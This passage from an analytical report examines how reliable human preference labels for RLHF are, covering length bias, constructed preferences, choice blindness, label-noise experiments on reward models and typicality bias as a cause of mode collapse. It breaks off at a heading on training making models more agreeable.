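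The higher-quality answer, however, was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, so anyone who always picked the longer answer would have easily outscored the lawyers. To see how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to exceed the excellent answer's length by about as much as the old version had fallen short of it. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent originally.

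If length helped and hurt by equal amounts, the midpoint, 57 percent, is an estimate of the result for answers of equal length. That is 7 points above chance, down from the original 20.3, so about 66 percent of the advantage was associated with length. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 94 percent. Some of that share may reflect useful content instead of length itself, but the lawyers may also have been quick partly because they used length as a shortcut.

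The experiment also didn't test whether thinking longer about a comparison makes it worse. The slower half of the comparisons was more accurate, with 70.8 percent favoring the higher level against 64.9 percent in the faster half, but this may be because more careful lawyers are slower. Contrary to expectation, lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice chose the higher level more often (74.3 percent) than those with at least 20 years (55.7 percent). Senior lawyers may be less impressed by long memos, though the data can't confirm this.

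The tasks came from only one profession, American commercial law. All six qualities rose and fell together, which made it easier to judge an answer as a whole, whereas real answers are often deep but unclear, or clear but incomplete. Different rubrics might also have done better. The result probably extends to other long documents whose quality is hard to itemize, such as consulting reports. I wouldn't expect it to hold for a medical answer with one dangerous error, where a checklist that includes verifying the dose could be far more useful than an overall impression.

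### Aids to deliberation

Developers can try to improve deliberation by asking raters for written reasons, which seems to help with puzzles that have a right answer but may do harm in matters of taste. They could therefore ask raters to justify their judgments of factual claims, but let them choose between poems before explaining why, so that the explanation can't change the choice.

Giving raters criteria before they choose carries a similar risk. Raters then know what to judge, which matters when "helpful" has several meanings, but the legal rubrics show that a long list can hide the difference between two answers. Yang and colleagues propose using a rubric to prepare raters for a comparison instead of to produce a score. This would keep the comparison easy while reminding raters to check the citations, but they did not test it.

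Search tools can give raters knowledge they lack. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanations too much when those were wrong. Showing both was no better than showing the passages alone. When raters have to judge a confident answer, giving them a source to read may therefore be safer than giving them a model's explanation.

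Critiques written by a model carry the same danger, but they can direct a rater's attention to errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to point out problems in code. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is good evidence for code, where a rater can test a criticism by running the program, but a criticism of a poem's tone is much harder to test.

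Raters could also abstain when they don't know enough to choose. Suppose a rater can identify the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest. If forced to choose every time, the rater would be right about 80 times. With an option to abstain, the developer would get 60 correct labels and know which 40 pairs to send to someone better qualified. But people don't always realize when they are guessing, and a rater who wants to finish early could abstain on every long answer. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and did so up to 22 percent of the time depending on the task, but the study did not measure whether skipping improved the remaining judgments.

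### The quick judgment or the reflective one

Even if deliberation changes a label, the new label may not be the one a developer should want. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a confident medical answer at first glance, but only 40 still prefer it after checking its claims. The answer has a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.85 under the quick labels and trails by 0.41 under the reflective ones. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the answer leads by 0.20, which matches neither the raters' quick preference nor their reflective one.

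For medical advice, the reflective judgment is the better one to use, because the patient will live with the consequences and the raters changed their minds after learning something. The case for reflection is weaker for a poem, because its readers will enjoy it or not in the few seconds they spend on it, and a rater who has analyzed it for five minutes is no longer much like them.

Judgments made after reflection may not even be more stable. In five experiments reported in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) found that people's preferences became less consistent when they deliberated. Consistent labels can still be wrong, but if a rater keeps switching between answers without learning any new facts, there is little reason to treat the last answer as the true one.

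A developer could record both a rater's first judgment and their considered one by asking for a quick choice, giving the rater time and tools to check it, and then allowing a revision with a note of what prompted it. If the rater found a false claim, the revised label should count. But when a rater comparing two poems only thought of a better argument for the other one, the first choice may be closer to what a reader would feel.

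## Whether the preference existed before the question

A rater who reads two new poems about a goldfish can't already prefer one of them. At most, the rater has general tastes, such as a liking for rhyme, and applies them to the poems. If those tastes are firm, the rater will make the same choice next week or on a differently designed page, and the Bradley-Terry model requires little more than this consistency. But the tastes may be so weak that the wording of the question determines which one the rater applies. Or the rater may not care about either poem and choose one only because the form requires an answer.

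### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds, which call for different tests.

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | Settled tastes or values | Ask again later and in other words: the answer stays the same |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations are prominent during the question | Change the wording or layout but not the substance: the answer changes |
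| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a wish to complete the task | Ask exactly the same thing again: the two answers are unrelated |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading, inattention or a faulty form | Include an item with an obvious answer: the rater gets it wrong |

The political scientist Philip Converse provided the classic evidence for non-attitudes in 1964. He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that, on several issues, the first answer poorly predicted the second. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey answers also change a lot when "I don't know" is an option. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two finished answers is often easier than giving an opinion on an abstract issue, so Converse's results may overstate the problem for raters.

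The tests are less conclusive than the table suggests. A rater who always chooses the response on the left will give the same answer twice unless the researchers swap the order. A constructed preference can also produce the same answer twice, because the same page may bring the same considerations to mind each time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend can pass every test.

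A non-attitude is especially hard to distinguish from a very unstable constructed preference because both can produce the same erratic choices. Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one thing to another. This test relies on the researchers' judgment about the content and doesn't measure what the rater was thinking.

### How the question picks the winner

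The best evidence that people construct preferences comes from cases where two ways of asking produce opposite answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. They offered people one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

Suppose the first bet is a 90 percent chance of $10 and the second is a 30 percent chance of $32. Someone pricing each bet may start from the prize and adjust downward, which favors the second bet. The same person may pay more attention to the chance of winning when choosing between the two. If they choose the first bet but price it at $8 and the second at $10, no fixed utilities for the two bets fit both the choice and the prices.

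In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed a more general rule, that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they trade one attribute against another in numbers. In one of their problems, most people chose a road-safety program that saved more lives over a much cheaper one. Other people were asked to name the cost that would make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers usually implied the opposite preference. A rater might likewise choose an accurate but curt answer over a friendly one with a small error, yet give the friendly one a higher score.

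The number of options on the page can also reverse a preference. Hsee (1996) asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. Both dictionaries dated from 1993, but one had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw one dictionary, and others saw both. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices they were willing to pay:

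| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Someone who sees only the larger dictionary knows that a torn cover is bad but can't easily tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot, so the cover strongly affects the price. Someone who also sees the dictionary with 10,000 entries can tell that the larger one has twice as many, and the cover seems minor. People price the smaller dictionary $4 above the larger one when they see only one of them, and $8 below it when they see both.

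Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind and explained them with the evaluability hypothesis. When people judge an option by itself, they rely on features that are easy to evaluate without a comparison, even if other features matter more. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one.

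Raters usually see two answers, but users usually see one. Suppose one answer recommends 10 restaurants in a clean layout and another recommends 20 in a messy one. Raters who see both may choose the longer list, and the model will learn to write such lists. But a user who sees only the messy list may like it less than they would have liked the clean one.

That doesn't make separate judgments better, because a side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that matter in use. Anyone who plans to use the dictionary will probably be glad of the extra entries, which people noticed when they compared the two. A patient who reads only one answer about a drug may not realize that it leaves out a dangerous interaction, but a rater who also sees a complete answer could notice. The side-by-side format misleads when the difference it reveals matters only during the comparison.

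### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scores and comparisons agree for text written by a language model. They had people score individual answers from 1 to 7 and had people compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. In 58 percent of 500 comparisons, the choice did not match the order implied by the scores.

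The 58 percent includes more than reversed preferences. If someone gives both answers a 6 and then picks the first, that also counts as a disagreement. Such ties may have been common, because people gave about 80 percent of the answers a score above 4 and many of them a 7. But 58 percent is still high, since the rate would have been about 67 percent if the scores and choices had been unrelated and "first", "second" and "equal" had been equally common.

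People also disagreed when the format stayed the same. In the paired comparisons, a fourth rater matched the verdict of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, even with half credit when only one side had said "equal". Some of the 58 percent is therefore disagreement that would have appeared even if people had done the paired comparisons twice. Pairs with conflicting results also tended to be closer in quality.

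But the format itself seems to have had some effect. Bansal and colleagues describe cases in which people gave denser answers higher scores but favored accuracy in a direct comparison. This is what Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's rule predicts if accuracy is the most important attribute.

The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on either scores or comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 points and the score-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the score-trained system by 5. A developer who tests a model with the same kind of question that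 produced its training data may overestimate the benefit of that data.

Comparisons do avoid some problems with scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when experts scored aesthetic quality, their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 rather than 0.71 to 0.87.

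However, higher agreement doesn't show that the experts had firmer preferences. People who see both dictionaries may also agree more, because they can all see that one has twice as many entries.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk with language models and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, on which they expected people to disagree.

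Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. That larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have good reason to score differently.

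They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. They put each case in one of their four categories.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
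| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's political statement | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't conclude that 57 percent of PRISM scores are non-attitudes. A person who gave the same greeting a score of 60 every time would not appear in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each category is in the full dataset.

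The classifications also depend on whether the researchers could think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They could think of none for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. That result follows almost directly from their method, so it isn't independent evidence that the participants had no opinion.

It is also unclear whether the scores came from separate occasions, as Ghafouri and colleagues assume. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their first message and two to each later message. The later pairs came from the same model, so they could sometimes be identical. One of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples looks like such a pair. A participant thanked the model for its advice, then gave the same reply about investing tips scores of 100 and 50. This exact exchange seems unlikely to have happened in two separate conversations.

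If the identical replies appeared together, the different scores don't show that the participant forgot or changed an opinion. The participant may have thought the form required a winner, which would still be a problem with the data, but a different one.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 percent of 281 observations of these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

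Only one researcher judged whether two requests were equivalent. On average, people gave the first reactor request 79.6 and the second 64.7. The first was about ignoring alarms, while the second was about maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. Some people may have taken the second for a clumsy engineering question, though it was no safer than the first.

A pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software showed a different pattern. More than a fifth of the people gave the two requests scores over 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the differences went in both directions and largely canceled out. Collecting more ratings would therefore give a stable average for this pair, whereas for the reactor pair it would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

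Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between two answers, so they don't show how often a comparison label would change. Suppose a rater scores answer A at 85 one day and 65 the next, and answer B at 40 both times. The 20-point change counts as inconsistent, but the rater prefers A on both days. If B had scored 75 both times, the same change would have reversed the preference. In PluriHarms, people also judge requests rather than a model's answers to them.

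### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer keeps only consistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as among unrelated requests. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so on average their scores varied less within a theme. The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise, because it is associated with more permissive judgments.

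But the ratio can be high even when a rater hasn't contradicted themselves. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. A strict rater scores them 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and a more lenient one scores them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 90. If each rater's scores have a variance of 900 in random groups, their ratios are about 0.04 and 0.38. By this measure, the lenient rater is ten times as inconsistent, although both raters see the requests as increasingly harmful. The strict rater's scores vary less because the scale stops at 100.

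Different standards could therefore explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Personal traits are unlikely to explain the link. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while more educated people gave lower ones. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

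Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. To get this figure, they repeatedly sampled five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if their scores fell above 50 and not harmful if they fell below. Compared with sampling from everyone, sampling only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and sampling only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

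The 18.6 percent figure seems to combine both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. Removing the less consistent half alone changed 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent. Even that figure needs a comparison with the effect of removing random halves, because many requests were borderline and some verdicts would change whichever people the researchers removed. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects verdicts in close cases, but not that the more consistent raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

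### Defending a choice they didn't make

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that an option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. In the original experiment, published in 2005, researchers asked participants to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

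Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used answers from Anthropic's early preference data to test whether people notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After half of their choices, they saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they had picked it. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and the other 91 percent went undetected.

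In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

The participants chose before the swap, with both answers in front of them. To notice the change, they had to remember the text of an answer they had just read, without a label or the other answer to help them. Someone could have good reasons for choosing the clearer of two explanations and still forget its wording a moment later, so the undetected swaps don't show that 91 percent of the labels were wrong.

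Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. That would be true if a faulty website had reversed their labels, but ordinary labeling doesn't involve a swap. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the 91 percent figure doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

The participants' explanations suggest that many still had their original reasons in mind. Language models classified the explanations, and Wu reports that people checked the classifications. In 34.5 percent of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though that answer was no longer on the page. In 21 percent, it matched the answer that had replaced it, and in 35.5 percent it was too vague to match either. In the remaining 9 percent, the participant detected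 the swap.

Some participants may also have noticed more than they reported. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation afterward. They may have thought the swaps were technical errors or not worth mentioning.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about written explanations than about choices. If raters justify a choice after the answers have disappeared, a sensible explanation doesn't prove that they remember the choice correctly. This matters for datasets that use rationales for training, though their raters may still see both answers as they write.

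Other experiments Wu cites are better evidence that choice blindness can change preferences. After people accepted a swapped face as their choice, the false choice influenced what they chose later. Reversing people's answers to political questions also shifted their voting intentions. These results suggest that people partly infer what they like from what they think they chose. Wu did not ask participants to choose between the same answers again, so we don't know whether this happens with text.

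The participants' choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1 percent of the time. Agreement can be this low even when choices are not nearly random. If two people each have a two-thirds chance of picking the better answer, they will agree about 56 percent of the time. Two people with stable but different tastes could also agree that rarely. To tell unstable preferences from stable ones that differ between people, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice.

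### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, with one answer in each pair using personal information about them and the other not. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

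| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of the other 32 percent may have moved from "slightly better" to a tie rather than reversed their preference. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. Even the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 10 points.

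An agreement rate of 68 percent can also arise in very different ways. Leaving ties aside, suppose raters have fixed preferences on 36 percent of pairs and guess on the rest. They will repeat all the fixed choices and half the guesses, which gives 36 + 32 = 68 percent. But if raters instead have an 80 percent tendency to choose one answer in every pair, their agreement rate is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

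In the first case most of the labels are guesses, while in the second every label carries some information. Repeating each pair once can't distinguish the two cases, but repeating it several times could. If raters are guessing on most pairs, some pairs will get the same choice every time and others will split evenly.

The comparisons in this study were also unusual because the researchers selected pairs in which personal information had substantially changed the answer, and participants judged answers about their own lives. Their preferences might be more stable than a stranger's, but they might also change as participants got used to a model having personal information about them.

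After the repeat test, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where one answer was "much better". It predicted 72.8 percent of those choices, about the rate at which participants repeated them. A model can predict choices more often than raters repeat them. If raters have an 80 percent chance of choosing a particular answer in every pair, they will agree with themselves only 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts the more likely choice will be right 80 percent of the time.

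In another repeat test, from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the other eight changed by at most one point. People can therefore change a third of their ratings while their underlying judgment changes very little, though these ratings measured similarity rather than preference. In a pairwise comparison, such a small change would not alter the label if the rater strongly preferred one answer, but it could reverse the label if the two were nearly tied.

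Developers could add repeat tests to ordinary labeling at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a project that costs $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge one person's reliability on comparisons, because with 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points.

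### When a 75 percent tendency is enough

Defenders of standard preference models can accept that raters change their minds. In a random utility model, a rater who chooses A over B 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as a score gap of about 1.10. If asked twice, the rater would give the same answer only 62.5 percent of the time, but the direction and strength of the preference could still be estimated from enough labels.

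Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to understand constructed preferences. Someone judging a neutral answer about Kanye West may think of its balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on another. Both considerations are reasonable, and users will probably vary in the same way. If raters choose the neutral answer 75 percent of the time under conditions similar to actual use, 75 percent fairly summarizes their preferences.

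The reply is weaker when the tendency depends on something the model shouldn't learn. Suppose a rater chooses A 90 percent of the time under one wording of the question and 60 percent under an equivalent one. A developer who uses only one wording won't observe the 75 percent average, and will estimate a gap of 2.20 with the first wording or 0.41 with the second. Collecting more labels with the same wording makes the estimate more precise but no more representative.

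Non-attitudes cause little harm if raters without an opinion choose at random, because they will pick each answer half the time and the estimated gap between the answers will be close to zero. But a rater without an opinion may pick the longer answer 75 percent of the time because it looks more thorough. If A is longer, that rater's labels look the same as those of someone who weakly prefers A, and a model trained on them may learn to write longer answers.

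Developers can check for this by varying features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the question. If A still wins about 75 percent of the time, they can reasonably treat the result as a weak preference. If the winner depends on whether raters see the answers together or separately, averaging the two results may not help, because the difference between the formats isn't just noise. A developer whose users will see one answer at a time should also test some side-by-side winners on people who see only one answer.

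## What training does with errors in the labels

When a rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, the errors favor neither answer in the long run, so they mostly weaken what a reward model learns. A rater who mistakes length for quality consistently favors the longer answer, and the reward model learns to do the same. Both kinds of error appear in the dataset as ordinary comparison labels.

### Random errors and consistent ones

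Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer A if nobody made mistakes, and every label has the same chance ε (epsilon) of ending up the wrong way round. The share of labels that favor A is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

This is Cai and Li's attentiveness formula in different symbols. An error rate of 20 percent has the same effect as an attentiveness of 0.6. The table shows how that error rate affects three preferences of different strengths.

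| Share who really prefer A | Share of labels for A | Real score gap | Gap in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A stays ahead in every row, and would at any error rate below 50 percent. The errors mainly mean that the developer needs more labels. In the middle row, it takes almost four times as many to be equally sure that A is better. The errors also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so changing β, the strength of the penalty in RLHF, can't restore all the gaps at once.

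Now suppose A is better by 0.2, but B is longer and raters add 0.4 to the longer answer. The labels then imply a gap of −0.2, and raters choose A only 45 percent of the time. With 100 labels, that share has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the developer might still suspect that A is better. With 10,000 labels, the margin is 1 point, and the developer will be almost certain, wrongly, that B is better.

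Biases of this kind are easy to find in real datasets. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) predicts the preferred answer from the difference in length alone. This scores 0.609 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 0.594 on WebGPT and 0.673 on SHP, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of that may reflect useful content in the longer answers, but the preferred answer can also be worse. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety.

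### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose study of choice blindness appeared in the previous section, also measured how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. He trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, after reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels at random. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

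The margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. It halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. Accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed, falling by 0.9 points when 10 percent of labels were wrong, 2.5 points at 20 percent and 4.5 points at 30 percent. It dropped to chance only at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information.

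This is roughly what the formula predicts, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores, while the margin depends on their size. But a reward model that matched the choice rates exactly would lose half its margin at or before 25 percent corruption. Gemma's 33 percent is therefore more likely to reflect an imperfect fit, or the smooth curve that Wu drew through five levels of corruption, than recovery of the truth from bad labels.

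The reward model's accuracy held steady even though many of its verdicts changed. At 30 percent corruption, it reversed its verdict on about a fifth of the test pairs, but many of the new errors were offset by old errors it no longer made. A statistical comparison with a reward model trained on clean labels always detected corruption of 20 percent or more, but developers rarely have such a model. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that contained a scoring bug. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release.

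Random errors may also make a reward model rely more on surface features such as length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption. At 50 percent corruption, that correlation was 0.15, but the correlation between the rankings by score and by length was 0.39. Random labels can't produce a preference for length, so the preference at 50 percent probably came from the network or the way Wu trained it.

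In another experiment, Wu chose which 30 percent of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal in both reward models, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. He argues that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair is very improbable and so produces a large update. The experiment also exaggerates the harm that unsure raters do, because Wu reversed every close pair he selected, while a rater who can't tell two answers apart gets only about half of such pairs wrong.

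Finally, he tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model then scored that answer. As corruption increased, the benefit of choosing from more answers shrank, and at 50 percent it disappeared. The corrupted reward models' own scores for the selected answers, however, kept rising as N grew.

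The highest number in a random set also rises as the set grows. If scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 averages about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. A developer who watches only the reward during optimization can therefore see it rise steadily when the answers aren't improving. The clean reward model is imperfect too, because it was trained on judgments from the same raters. If they overvalue long answers, it probably scores those answers too high as well, and Wu's test can't detect that error.

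### How a taste for typical text narrows a model

Language models often become repetitive after post-training, a problem researchers call mode collapse. A model asked for a joke about cars in five separate conversations may tell the same joke each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of mode collapse to a consistent error in the labels, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor the more conventional of two equally good answers.

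To model this, they use the starting model's own probability for an answer, π_ref(y|x), as a measure of how typical it is. The reward learned from raters is then

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + c(x),

where u is the answer's real quality, α (alpha) is the weight that raters give to typicality, and c depends only on the prompt. As the report's opening section explained, the model that best balances reward against the penalty is

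π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Substituting the reward turns the exponential into three factors:

exp( r/β ) = exp( u/β ) · π_ref(y|x)^(α/β) · exp( c(x)/β ).

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. Multiplying the middle factor by the π_ref already in the formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(x, y)/β ).

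When answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose the starting model can write only two goldfish poems, the couplets with probability 0.6 and the looser poem with probability 0.4, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5 and the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The trained model writes the couplets 88 percent of the time, although neither poem is better. A perfect reward model and unlimited labels would not correct this imbalance, because the reward correctly describes what raters choose.

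To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used the original HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was to Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, two base models, meaning models that have only learned to predict text. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer people rated more helpful, and estimated α at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

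They also tested four other datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points. But GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of these datasets, and another mixes human and automatic labels. This test also didn't hold correctness fixed, so better answers may have been more predictable.

The measured α can't be used directly in the formula because the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 60/40 split becomes 61/39. The exponent is larger for shorter texts, about 1.3 for a 20-token joke, but still far too small to cause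 collapse. The study provides evidence that raters favor typical text, but not that this bias is strong enough to explain mode collapse.

Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear, well-organized answers may be both more predictable and more helpful, which would give raters a good reason to prefer them.

Training can make a model's outputs less varied even if raters don't prefer typical text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority's preference. If 60 percent of raters prefer one of two equally likely answers and β is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 98 percent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes collapse by itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*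 (2026) reviews other explanations, including the fixed layout of chat prompts and the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with the typicality account. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured the predictability of short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. The models' stories became 9 and 25 percent less surprising to an unrelated base model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After DPO, the first stage that used preference labels, the drops were 7 and 24 percent. Most of the change therefore came before the models had learned from any comparison. Predictability isn't quite the same as variety, but this timing is hard to explain if comparison labels are the main cause.

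Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. The result shows that a trained model can still produce varied answers, but not what narrowed the model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked a Zephyr model for a story with a probability under 10 percent, the stories were no less predictable than usual.

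### When training makes a model more agreeable

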